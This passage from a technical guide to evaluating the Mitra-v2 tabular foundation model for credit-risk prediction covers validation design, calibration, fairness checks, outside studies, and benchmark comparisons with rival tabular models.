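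By default, mitra-finetune makes its eight validation folds without regard to dates. The user can instead pass the validation loans to `fit` as `X_val` and `y_val`, and mitra-finetune then uses them to check every copy's progress. According to AutoGluon, setting `MITRA_VAL_IN_SUPPORT=1` also lets the copies use these recent loans as support rows when they predict.

All of a borrower's loans should go on the same side of the split, or the model may do well by recognising the borrower. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, likewise keeps related samples together where appropriate, including molecules that share a core structure. The lender should also drop any column that its staff fill in only after a default, such as collection fees.

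The number of defaults in the test set limits how precisely the trial can measure a model's performance. With 3,000 test loans, 750 of them defaults, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.011. With 1,000 loans and 50 defaults, the standard error is about 0.04. The difference in AUC between two models tested on the same loans usually has a smaller standard error.

### Choosing the score and the rival

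The score should reflect the decision. Suppose a default costs the lender $10,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000. Approving an applicant with default probability $p$ makes money on average if

$$1{,}000\,(1-p) > 10{,}000\,p,$$

which is true when $p$ is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A suitable score is the total profit from approving every test applicant below that cutoff. AUC is better if the lender only needs a ranking, for example to decide which accounts to review first.

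The choice of score can change which model ranks first. Among the models in TabBioMed, RealTabPFN-2.5 led on AUC for two-class tasks, but TabICLv2 did better on log loss and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The lender should therefore choose the score before tuning, and tune every model for it.

Boosted trees need a thorough hyperparameter search. *Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave each tunable method 20 trials per fold. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues allowed up to 100 configurations, within six hours for a fixed split or two hours per fold. They point out that equal time limits don't produce equally thorough searches, because slow models try fewer configurations.

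Twenty trials is a modest search, and a lender can run more because boosted trees fit quickly. Both models should also receive the same information, so if the analyst adds debt as a share of income for the trees, Mitra-v2 should get that column too. Logistic regression is a useful second baseline because it takes almost no time to fit and lets the analyst measure how much the complicated models improve on it.

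### Checking the probabilities

To check calibration, the lender can sort the test loans by predicted probability of default, divide them into ten groups and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of loans that defaulted. It should also make the same comparison across all the loans, because a model can rank borrowers well and still predict too few defaults.

In the tests by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 had the best AUC but underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. On 10,000 loans, that means 142 more defaults than predicted. TabICLv2 underestimated the rate by 0.68 points, CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27, and logistic regression was almost exactly right on average.

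Mitra-v2 needs this check on large two-class tables in particular, because it balances the classes in its support rows. One common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to loans that the model didn't learn from:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability and $p'$ is the corrected probability. In the earlier example with 40,000 loans, balancing could triple the predicted odds of default. If that were the only distortion, the fit would give $b$ close to 1 and $a$ close to −1.10, the natural logarithm of one third.

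If you don't supply an external validation set, the package also stores its held-out predictions for the training loans in `val_proba_`. For new applicants, it instead averages the predictions of eight copies of the model, so it is safer to fit the correction to a separate set of loans, using predictions made exactly as the lender would make them for new applicants.

### Reading the result of ten splits

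One time-based test can favour a model by luck, and few lenders have enough years of data for many such tests. A lender can add repeated splits within the older loans. Suppose it divides the loans issued before 2024 at random ten times, each time putting 80 per cent of borrowers in training and 20 per cent in testing. The invented results are:

| Split | Mitra-v2 AUC | Tuned CatBoost AUC | Difference |
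|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.772 | 0.764 | +0.008 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.763 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.770 | +0.011 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 0.760 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.761 | +0.008 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.769 | +0.007 |
| 7 | 0.763 | 0.759 | +0.004 |
| 8 | 0.770 | 0.765 | +0.005 |
| 9 | 0.767 | 0.764 | +0.003 |
| 10 | 0.779 | 0.765 | +0.014 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.764 | +0.006 |

Mitra-v2's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.007 across the splits, which is more than its average lead. But both models tend to do badly on the same splits, so the differences in the last column are more informative. Their standard deviation $s$ is 0.0046.

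If the ten splits were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be $s/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.0015, and the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.003 to 0.009. That would be a clear win. However, the splits reuse the same loans, so they provide less information than ten separate datasets. A common correction increases the standard error to

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}} = 0.0046 \times \sqrt{0.1 + 0.25} \approx 0.0027$$

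where $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of test and training loans. The interval now runs from just below zero to 0.012. Mitra-v2 is probably better, but the lender can't rule out a tie.

A lead of 0.006 means that, among 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, Mitra-v2 ranks six more correctly. The lender should decide before the trial how large a gain would justify changing models, then check whether the lead holds on the 2025 test loans. If Mitra-v2 does better on the random splits but worse on the 2025 loans, the likely reason is that borrowers or economic conditions have changed.

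### Measuring time and cost

The time for each model should run from the raw table to the finished predictions, on the hardware the lender would use. This includes tuning for boosted trees and the prediction call for Mitra-v2, since the model is fine-tuned during that call.

Scoring applicants in one daily batch would take about 54 processor-hours a year, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most if the processor rents for several dollars an hour. The delay may matter more than the cost, because an applicant won't wait nine minutes for an online decision. For online decisions, the lender would have to save the fitted copies or use zero-shot prediction, and should then test that version of the model.

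### What outside studies of Mitra found

Tao and colleagues released the Mitra-v2 weights with a list of published studies that had used Mitra. Those studies almost certainly used Mitra-v1, since they came out before the v2 weights did. Tao and colleagues also report the studies' results selectively, as the credit study shows.

Baesens and colleagues tested Mitra-v1 zero-shot on 14 loan-default datasets, using five-fold cross-validation. Amazon's list gives Mitra-v1's average AUC as 0.724, apparently from an earlier version of the study with 29 methods, but omits that Mitra was among the weakest methods. In the current version, which compares 33 methods, TabPFN-3 leads with 0.764 and CatBoost has 0.750.

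Mitra did even worse at predicting what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. It came last of 27 methods on seven datasets, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.166, compared with 0.537 for TabPFN-3 and 0.487 for CatBoost. $R^2$ has no lower limit, so very poor results on one or two datasets could account for much of Mitra's low average.

The set-up explains some of the weakness. Mitra-v1 was built for at most 10,000 rows, and nine of the 14 default datasets are larger. But only two of the seven loss datasets exceed that limit, so size can't be the main problem for them. Zero-shot use also lowered accuracy somewhat. On the TabZilla collection, Zhang and colleagues raised Mitra-v1's average AUC from 0.905 to 0.913 with ensembling and fine-tuning. A similar gain on the credit data would close less than a third of the gap to CatBoost.

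The results were better in survival analysis, which predicts when an event will happen. Some outcomes are unknown because the records end first. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, Kim, Lai and Zhang (2026) turned the problem into classification by making a row for each case at each of several points in time, labeled by whether the event had happened by then. For a loan still in good standing when the records end at 14 months, the labels at 6 and 12 months are "no", and the method leaves out the rows for 18 and 24 months.

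In the first version of the study, Mitra-v1 had the best average rank of seven methods on 43 datasets. It averaged 2.8, compared with 2.9 for XGBoost on the same converted rows and 3.1 for Cox regression, a standard statistical method. The standard errors were 0.2 to 0.3, so these differences are too small to separate the three methods. Amazon calls the datasets clinical, but they also cover unemployment and equipment failure.

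Mitra also led on five datasets in which the predictors change over time, with an AUC of 0.693 against 0.642 for the runner-up. Amazon's list cites this result, but Mitra no longer leads in the revised study, which has six such datasets, an additional rival method and a different way of dividing time. Mitra's AUC is now 0.655, while an older statistical approach called joint modelling leads with 0.681. Mitra's average rank is 6.3 out of 11, or 5.0 for a variant that predicts the risk within each interval. Six datasets are too few to separate most of the methods, so the original five were also too few to establish Mitra's lead.

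The revised study also expanded the main comparison to 54 datasets. Kim and colleagues found that the best classification-based models ranked people better than established survival methods mainly on small datasets. With more than 700 training rows, the typical gain was close to zero. On datasets with fewer than 200 rows, all these models ranked people well but gave less accurate probabilities than the best established method, as measured by Brier score, so AUC alone would have been misleading.

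Tao and colleagues summarise the other studies in a sentence or two each:

| Task | Test | Result for Mitra |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead electricity prices | German and Spanish markets, zero-shot, with a training window that moves forward in time | Most accurate of four basic forecasters |
| Crash severity | 18,073 crashes in Texas involving glare, four deep-learning models | 93.3% accuracy, with the most balanced predictions |
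| Customer churn | Nine public datasets, six tabular foundation models and conventional methods | Foundation models won as a group |
| Supplier lead times | Procurement data from customers of Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, zero-shot | More accurate than TabICLv2 |
| Urban land values | Rents in Dortmund, zero-shot and fine-tuned | Close to a combination of conventional models |
| Choice of transport | A Swiss travel survey | 77.7% accuracy, against 63.7% for a standard economic model |

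The electricity result is the most relevant to a lender with a forecasting problem, because the test kept the data in chronological order. The other results are harder to interpret from Amazon's summaries. For crashes, 93.3 per cent is impressive only if the most common severity class makes up a much smaller share of crashes than that. For churn, Amazon doesn't say where Mitra ranked among the six foundation models, and for lead times it gives no comparison with boosted trees.

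In the transport study, the researchers had to add a second model to make the predictions economically valid, for instance so that raising the price of a journey never increases the predicted chance that people choose it. A lender may have similar requirements, such as that a higher income never increases an applicant's predicted risk, and should test for them separately.

Mitra-v2 beat Mitra-v1 on all 26 classification datasets that both could handle, so these studies probably understate what the new version can do. They are still a good reason to run a trial, because Mitra-v1 also had good benchmark averages but did poorly on credit data.

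### TabBioMed and the credit tests of similar models

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues published TabBioMed in November 2026. It compares 23 models, not including Mitra, on 94 datasets from fields such as health records, genomics and drug discovery. At least one foundation model ranked in the top five on 88 datasets. At least one tree-based method did so on 57, a conventional neural network on 48, and a simpler method such as linear regression on 41.

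The individual models were much closer together than these counts suggest. The table shows five of the 21 models that could handle every type of task.

| Model | Type | Average rank | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 8.0 | 24.2 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Foundation model | 8.0 | 76.3 |
| TabM | Conventional neural network | 8.2 | 0.42 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 9.1 | 0.05 |
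| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 10.0 | 0.02 |

The differences among the top ten models, which include all five in the table, were not statistically significant. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, TabDPT the best average score, and RealTabPFN-2.5 the highest Elo rating after tuning. LightGBM predicted about 1,200 times as fast as TabICLv2, so a hospital that needs instant answers might reasonably prefer it.

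Foundation models also ran into memory and time limits. RealTabPFN-2.5 finished on only 84 of the 94 datasets. On classification tables with both many rows and many columns, a foundation model called iLTM came first, followed by two conventional networks, RealMLP and TabM. (Four of TabBioMed's authors also helped develop iLTM.)

In the credit study, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew as datasets got smaller and defaults became rarer. When Baesens and colleagues cut large datasets down to 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677. With 30,000 loans, the scores were 0.763 and 0.754. With a 15 per cent default rate, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783 and CatBoost 0.770, while at 0.25 per cent they scored 0.718 and 0.683. CatBoost ran with its default settings in these experiments, so tuning might narrow the gaps. A lender with a new product and few past defaults still has more to gain from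 trying a foundation model than one with a long history.

### Changing conditions and fairness

Cross-validation on past loans can't show how a model will perform in a recession. Baesens and colleagues call for tests on data from later periods and other institutions, and warn that a model's pretraining may suit some portfolios badly. They also note that lenders observe outcomes only for the applicants they accepted. A trial on past loans therefore leaves out rejected applicants, who may behave differently.

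With an in-context model, it is easy to test whether using only recent data helps when conditions change. The lender can run Mitra-v2 with only the last two years of loans as support rows, then with all of them, and compare the scores on the validation loans. Recent loans are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and Baesens and colleagues treat which choice is better as an open question.

They also suggest that pretraining on broad synthetic data might weaken the historical biases in a lender's records and lead to fairer decisions. They didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt it, because the support rows come from those same records. If a lender's past practices made defaults more common in one group, for example through worse loan terms, the model can pick up that pattern from the labels. Removing the group column may not help if other columns, such as postcode, are closely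 related to it.

A basic fairness check takes the applicants who repaid and compares the share of each group that the model would have refused at the lender's actual cutoff. The lender should also compare predicted and actual default rates within each group, since a model can be well calibrated overall but overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for another.

Small groups need extra attention with Mitra-v2. If a two-class table exceeds the support cap, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the loans would supply only about 330 of the 16,384 support rows, though balancing the classes could change that number. The group's errors are also hard to measure, because a test set of 3,000 loans would include only about 60 from the group, perhaps 15 of them defaults. The lender may have to combine several years of test results to tell whether the model treats the group differently.

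## Choosing between Mitra-v2 and its rivals

A lender planning a trial had more models to choose from by Amazon's announcement on 10 November 2026 than when Mitra-v2 was released two months earlier. By then, Mitra-v2 no longer led the single-model field and ranked ninth on TabArena, almost 200 points behind NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular. It still has a permissive licence and has performed well on tables with many classes.

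### The models Amazon compared

| Option | Parameters | Pretraining data | Commercial use | Main limit | Time per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra-v2 | 76–77 million | Synthetic | Yes | 16,384 or 32,768 support rows at one time | 9–10 minutes |
| TabFM | 1.6 billion | Accounts differ | No | Ten classes | 2–3 minutes |
| EXAONE Tabular | 20–60 million | Synthetic | Check LG's terms | Less accurate than Mitra-v2 with more than ten classes | Seconds |
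| TabPFN-3 | 53–58 million | Synthetic | Check Prior Labs' terms | 1 million rows, 2,000 features | Probably under 20 seconds |
| TabICLv2 | 28 million | Synthetic | Yes | Pretraining tables had at most 60,000 rows and 100 features | Probably under 20 seconds |
| AutoGluon portfolio | Many models | Varies by model | Depends on the preset | Slow to fit | Up to 4 hours |
| Tuned boosted trees | No pretrained network | None | Yes | New search for every table | Minutes to many hours |

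The times for the first three models come from Tao and colleagues. The time for TabPFN-3 is a rough estimate based on reports from Prior Labs. The company reports that TabPFN-3's successor, TabPFN-3.5, takes a tenth of TabFM's time, which would be 12 to 18 seconds on a typical table. It also reports that TabPFN-3 is up to twice as fast as TabPFN-3.5.

Grabocka timed several methods on Give Me Some Credit, a large public dataset of borrowers. TabICLv2 took half as long as TabPFN-3 to fit, and CatBoost took nearly five times as long as TabPFN-3. But CatBoost took only about an eighth as long as TabICLv2 to make predictions, and about a sixteenth as long as TabPFN-3. Prediction time matters more to a lender who fits a model once a month and scores applicants all day.

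A model's size does not reliably predict its speed. TabFM has 21 times as many parameters as Mitra-v2 but finishes sooner, because it predicts in a single forward pass (Google Research, *Introducing TabFM*), while Mitra-v2 fine-tunes eight copies of itself. A small model does, however, fit on a cheaper processor.

TabFM's licence is a bigger obstacle for a lender. According to Ning and colleagues, Google released the model for non-commercial research, so a lender can't use it to approve loans unless Google agrees to different terms. AutoGluon's best preset has a similar restriction, as its name, "noncommercial", indicates. In the September ranking, that preset rated 51 points above AutoGluon's "extreme" preset, so it would be expected to win about 57 per cent of comparisons between the two.

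In Amazon's report, Tao and colleagues call TabFM's training data undocumented, but Huang describes it as synthetic in a November 2026 paper on company earnings. Google announced TabFM in June and published a technical paper in September, after Amazon's report came out that month, so the report may be out of date on this point. Whether the data is synthetic matters because synthetic pretraining would rule out any overlap with the benchmark data.

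Outside tests of TabFM are mostly favourable. In Huang's study, it forecast changes in earnings more accurately than several tree-based models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabFM scored higher than both XGBoost and LightGBM on five of eight medical tables and tied on one. It scored lower on the two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC and eICU. The difference on MIMIC was within the noise, but on eICU TabFM scored 0.771 to XGBoost's 0.792.

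### Models released after Mitra-v2

Prior Labs published its report on TabPFN-3.5 on 14 September 2026. The model has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as TabPFN-3, and accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features. The smaller TabPFN-3.5-Fast has 84 million parameters and runs up to six times as fast. The code has an Apache-2.0 licence, but the weights have Prior Labs' own licence, which is worth reading before commercial use.

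LimiX-2 followed on 16 September, reportedly with a TabArena rating of 1,935. Nums AI released Causilo at about the same time. Causilo is small, with 36 million parameters for classification and 37 million for regression, according to *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026).

NVIDIA announced Kumo Tabular on 29 September. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes three sizes, S, M and L, with 27, 61 and 214 million parameters. Jingang Qu also led the work on TabICLv2. NVIDIA pretrained all three models on synthetic tables only and released the weights under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for models. Unlike Amazon, it also released the table generator and the pretraining code.

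Kumo Tabular and Mitra-v2 both alternate between attention within columns and attention within rows. Mitra-v2 keeps a separate embedding for every cell through all 12 layers. Kumo Tabular alternates four or six times, then compresses each row into one embedding and passes these embeddings to a second network that compares rows. It also routes attention within columns through a fixed set of 128 or 256 learned points, so the computation for this step grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than its square.

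Amazon's experiments left open whether a larger Mitra-v2 would be more accurate, although Tao and colleagues concluded that neither depth nor parameter count was limiting its performance. In NVIDIA's tests, larger versions of Kumo Tabular did better on all eight benchmarks. The M version, whose second network has 24 layers instead of 12, beat the S version on 34 of 36 TabArena classification datasets. NVIDIA also trained the larger versions on more tables (32, 64 and 128 million in the first stage for the three sizes), so the gains can't be attributed to size alone. But the results make it more likely that a larger Mitra-v2, trained for longer, would be more accurate.

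A small model from the Chinese company Bairong offers a cleaner test of the training data. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from TabICLv2 and changed its table generator and network separately. Their changes to the generator included varying the functions in the causal graphs more widely, making the class sizes less even, and no longer distorting regression targets after computing them.

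| Version | Regression Elo | Classification Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 1,688 | 1,571 |
| TabICLv2's network with the new generator | 1,916 | 1,583 |
| TabAbax, with the new generator and a new network | 2,024 | 1,647 |

Better synthetic tables account for two thirds of the improvement in regression but only about a sixth in classification. Mitra-v2 also improved more in regression than in classification. Its new generator may be part of the reason, but Amazon changed the regression output at the same time.

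### Amazon's claim on 10 November

Cheng and colleagues also published the full TabArena ranking as of October 2026, with 99 entries in one pool. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Gap to best | Classification Elo | Regression Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L | 1,957.2 | +161/−100 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948.0 | +128/−83 | 3.3% | 1,929 | 2,269 |
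| Kumo Tabular-M | 1,898.1 | +105/−77 | 5.9% | 1,873 | 2,250 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859.1 | +102/−65 | 7.6% | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| Kumo Tabular-S | 1,797.4 | +80/−56 | 8.9% | 1,776 | 2,118 |
| TabFM | 1,781.0 | +102/−98 | 6.6% | 1,778 | 2,003 |
| Causilo | 1,780.3 | +81/−49 | 9.1% | 1,770 | 2,039 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,772.0 | +84/−55 | 9.0% | 1,780 | 1,950 |
| Mitra-v2 | 1,760.9 | +92/−68 | 8.4% | 1,757 | 1,988 |
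| EXAONE Tabular | 1,741.8 | +68/−50 | 9.7% | 1,754 | 1,896 |
| TabAbax | 1,676.0 | +74/−58 | 11.1% | 1,647 | 2,024 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,625.9 | +61/−45 | 11.7% | 1,626 | 1,807 |
| Xiaomi-TabLDM | 1,583.4 | +60/−56 | 12.2% | 1,579 | 1,777 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561.0 | +56/−52 | 12.5% | 1,571 | 1,688 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,410.5 | +27/−26 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 1,515 |

Mitra-v2 ranks ninth overall and in both classification and regression. The ratings imply that Kumo Tabular-L would beat it on 76 per cent of datasets, LimiX-2 on 75 per cent and TabPFN-3.5 on 64 per cent. The rating intervals of Kumo Tabular-L and LimiX-2 lie entirely above Mitra-v2's, so they are not tied with it. The intervals of the other higher-ranked models overlap with Mitra-v2's, and the differences between it and TabFM, Causilo or TabPFN-3.5-Fast are too small to be meaningful.

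Kong's statement that Mitra-v2 leads the single-model field was therefore wrong when Amazon published it. It fits the 3 September ranking, where Mitra-v2 was one point ahead of TabFM, but that lead lasted less than two weeks. The statement also can't be defended by excluding Kumo Tabular-L as not a single model, because Kumo Tabular-L averages up to 16 predictions from one set of weights, which is at least as close to a single model as Mitra-v2's eight fine-tuned copies.

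Xiaomi-TabLDM is the only recent release from a large company that rates clearly below Mitra-v2. Based on their ratings, Mitra-v2 has a 74 per cent chance of beating Xiaomi-TabLDM on a given dataset.

Mitra-v2's reported first place on ScoringBench, a benchmark of predicted distributions, also looks doubtful. When Qu and colleagues checked the leaderboard on 19 October, Kumo Tabular-L had an average CRPS rank of 1.84, and the best model from another developer, LimiX-2, had 4.96. Kumo Tabular-L came first on 28 of the 37 scoring rules and point metrics, and TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2 shared the other nine. Mitra-v2 could have come first only after that date, or on one of the 14 remaining metrics, which are diagnostics.

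### Who has checked the newer results?

TabArena's maintainers publish the October results on their own leaderboard, which compares all the models under the same rules and in the same pool. These results are better evidence than a rating in a company's announcement, though the maintainers may not have run every model themselves. Two reports that copy the leaderboard are not independent evidence.

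Some results have been checked further. Nums AI reportedly announced a score of 1,792.9 for Causilo, and a TabArena maintainer who reran the model got about 1,794. NVIDIA, a competitor of LimiX-2's developer, compared 41 entries on 261 TALENT datasets, and LimiX-2 had the highest rating outside the Kumo family, 1,576 against 1,633 for Kumo Tabular-L. For the older models, Machine Learning Times' *Tabular LLMs* (2026) describes an independent reproduction of a 28-million-parameter model with unrestricted open weights, which matches TabICLv2.

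TabPFN-3.5 has also done well in an outside study of customers who leave a telecoms company. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) measured the profit a company could expect if it used each model to choose which customers to try to keep. Expected profit was significantly higher with TabPFN-3.5 than with tuned boosted trees on two of five datasets, by 1.9 and 7.6 per cent. None of the study's 20 main comparisons significantly favoured the trees. TabPFN-2.5, from the same developer, did not differ significantly from the trees on Cell2Cell, the larger of those two datasets, so an older tabular foundation model's results are a poor guide to how a newer one will perform.

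The people who run TabArena still have interests in the outcome. David Holzmüller, a co-author of Nick Erickson's, also worked on Kumo Tabular, and Erickson worked on TabPFN-3.5. Cheng and colleagues had less reason to favour either model, since the ranking they reproduced puts their own model eleventh.

During development, NVIDIA checked its progress on parts of TabArena, which Amazon also used, and on parts of TALENT and BeyondArena, so its scores on these benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Kumo Tabular-L also came first on five benchmarks that NVIDIA doesn't list among its development data, including collections of Raman spectra and biomedical tables. Mitra-v2's only comparable result outside TabArena and TALENT is the unconfirmed one on ScoringBench.

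### Comparing ratings from different pools

Before October, anyone comparing Mitra-v2 with the newer models had to use ratings from separate announcements. This is risky because a model's Elo rating depends on which other models it is compared with. Setting the default random forest at 1,000 fixes only one point on the scale, and the gaps between the other models' ratings can still change.

| Model | September, 85 entries | October, 99 entries | Change |
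|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,773.5 | 1,781.0 | +7.5 |
| LightGBM, tuned ensemble | 1,404.0 | 1,410.5 | +6.5 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,637.5 | 1,625.9 | −11.6 |
| Mitra-v2 | 1,774.6 | 1,760.9 | −13.7 |

Some ratings rose and others fell, so you can't convert one ranking into the other by subtracting a constant. TabFM went from one point behind Mitra-v2 to 20 points ahead, most likely because the new entries beat Mitra-v2 more often than they beat TabFM. Small corrections to the stored results could also have contributed.

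A shared model allows a rough comparison. Causilo's announcement reportedly put it at 1,792.9 and TabFM at 1,764.4, a lead of 28.5 points. In Amazon's ranking, Mitra-v2 led TabFM by 1.1 points. The estimated difference between Causilo and Mitra-v2 is

$$(1{,}792.9 - 1{,}764.4) - (1{,}774.6 - 1{,}773.5) = 27.4$$

Once both models were in the same pool, the difference was 19.4 points. Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 led TabFM by 84 points, so the same method puts it about 83 points above Mitra-v2. In the October pool, the difference between TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 was 98 points.

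These two estimates had the right sign and were off by 8 and 15 points. Larger errors are possible, since Causilo's lead over TabFM went from 28.5 points in the announcement to slightly below zero in October. The method can show that a model 100 or 200 points ahead is probably better, but it can't rank TabFM, Causilo and Mitra-v2. It also works only within one benchmark. Kumo Tabular-L is first in both NVIDIA's copy of the TabArena ranking and BeyondArena, but its rating is 1,962 in the former and 1,426 in the latter.

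### Why a general language model is no substitute

A lender who already pays for a general language model might wonder whether it can also predict defaults. In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, giving it each table in a single message.

The experiment varied the number of columns by replacing the original ones with randomly weighted sums of them. A loan table's income, debt and years in job might become two mixed columns, or three. On 31 datasets, the eight conventional methods stayed level or improved as the number of mixed columns rose, because more mixtures preserve more of the original information. The language model got worse, and with about 16 columns or more it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class.

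A second test kept the information constant by spreading artificial two-column data over as many as 64 columns. The conventional methods again stayed level or improved, and the language model again declined quickly.

Other experiments ruled out simpler explanations. When one column contained the answer, the model found it among as many as 60 other columns and copied it, so it could read a wide table. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time helped. The model seems to have difficulty combining many columns, though the experiments don't show why.

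The test was deliberately narrow, giving the language model one pass and no tools. With tools, a language model can write a program that fits LightGBM or runs Mitra-v2, and the accuracy then depends mostly on which tabular model it uses. The random mixtures also have no meaningful names, so the language model couldn't use information from its training about debt and default. That information might help on a small table with clear headings. Newer language models may also do better. Garnelo works for a company that makes a tabular foundation model and so has an interest in the result.

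For a table with dozens of numerical columns, the evidence favours a tabular model. A language model is more useful for preparing the data and running the comparison.

### Which model for which need

**Speed.** Once tuned, boosted trees usually predict fastest. Among foundation models, Kumo Tabular-S and TabPFN-3.5-Fast both rate slightly above Mitra-v2 and need no fine-tuning. Both can also process the labelled rows once and reuse the result for each new applicant. In NVIDIA's tests, with the training rows already processed, all three sizes of Kumo Tabular predicted 1,000 rows in under four seconds on an H100, for tables with up to ten classes. LimiX-2 is a poor choice when speed matters, since Kumo Tabular-L predicted 36 times as fast on the same kind of processor.

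For classification with more than ten classes, Mitra-v2 has the best published result, ranking first on the twelve TALENT datasets of this kind. That comparison predates the newest models. Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 also accept more than ten classes and are worth testing alongside it, but TabFM can't handle that many.

Mitra-v2, TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular all have open licences that allow commercial use. Kumo Tabular-L is the most accurate of the three on TabArena, and NVIDIA's release of it is also more complete than Amazon's release of Mitra-v2. For example, a lender whose regulator asks how the model was trained could inspect the generator that made Kumo Tabular's training tables.

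**Regression.** Kumo Tabular-L leads Mitra-v2 by 407 points in the October regression ranking, which implies that it would win on 91 per cent of datasets. Its average gap to the best method is 0.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Mitra-v2. The ranking covers only 13 datasets, but the two models' intervals don't overlap. TabAbax also rates slightly above Mitra-v2, with less than half the parameters. A lender who needs the whole distribution of losses should compare Kumo Tabular-L with TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2, which did better on the ScoringBench rules that score the predicted density.

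For the lowest risk of a bad result, Tao and colleagues recommend an AutoGluon portfolio, but the best portfolio's average gap in September was 7.4 per cent, no better than Mitra-v2's 7.1 per cent. LimiX-2 now has the smallest gap on TabArena, followed by Kumo Tabular-L. On the more varied BeyondArena, Kumo Tabular-L has the smallest gap at 7.8 per cent, followed by Kumo Tabular-M at 9.3 and LimiX-2 at 10.1. These are averages, so any of the models can still do badly on a particular table.

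The kind of data matters as much as a model's average performance. On BeyondArena's grouped tasks, which resemble lending through a new branch, Kumo Tabular-L came fourth, behind a tuned LightGBM ensemble and two tuned neural networks. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows, it came ninth, mostly behind tuned networks and trees. A lender with either kind of data should include tuned boosted trees in its trial, regardless of the TabArena ranking.

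BeyondArena's temporal tasks provide the most relevant results for predicting next year's defaults from past loans. TabPFN-3.5 came first on these tasks, and Kumo Tabular-L came third, only three points behind. Mitra-v2 has no entry on BeyondArena, so a lender who prefers it would have to rely on a trial with their own loans.
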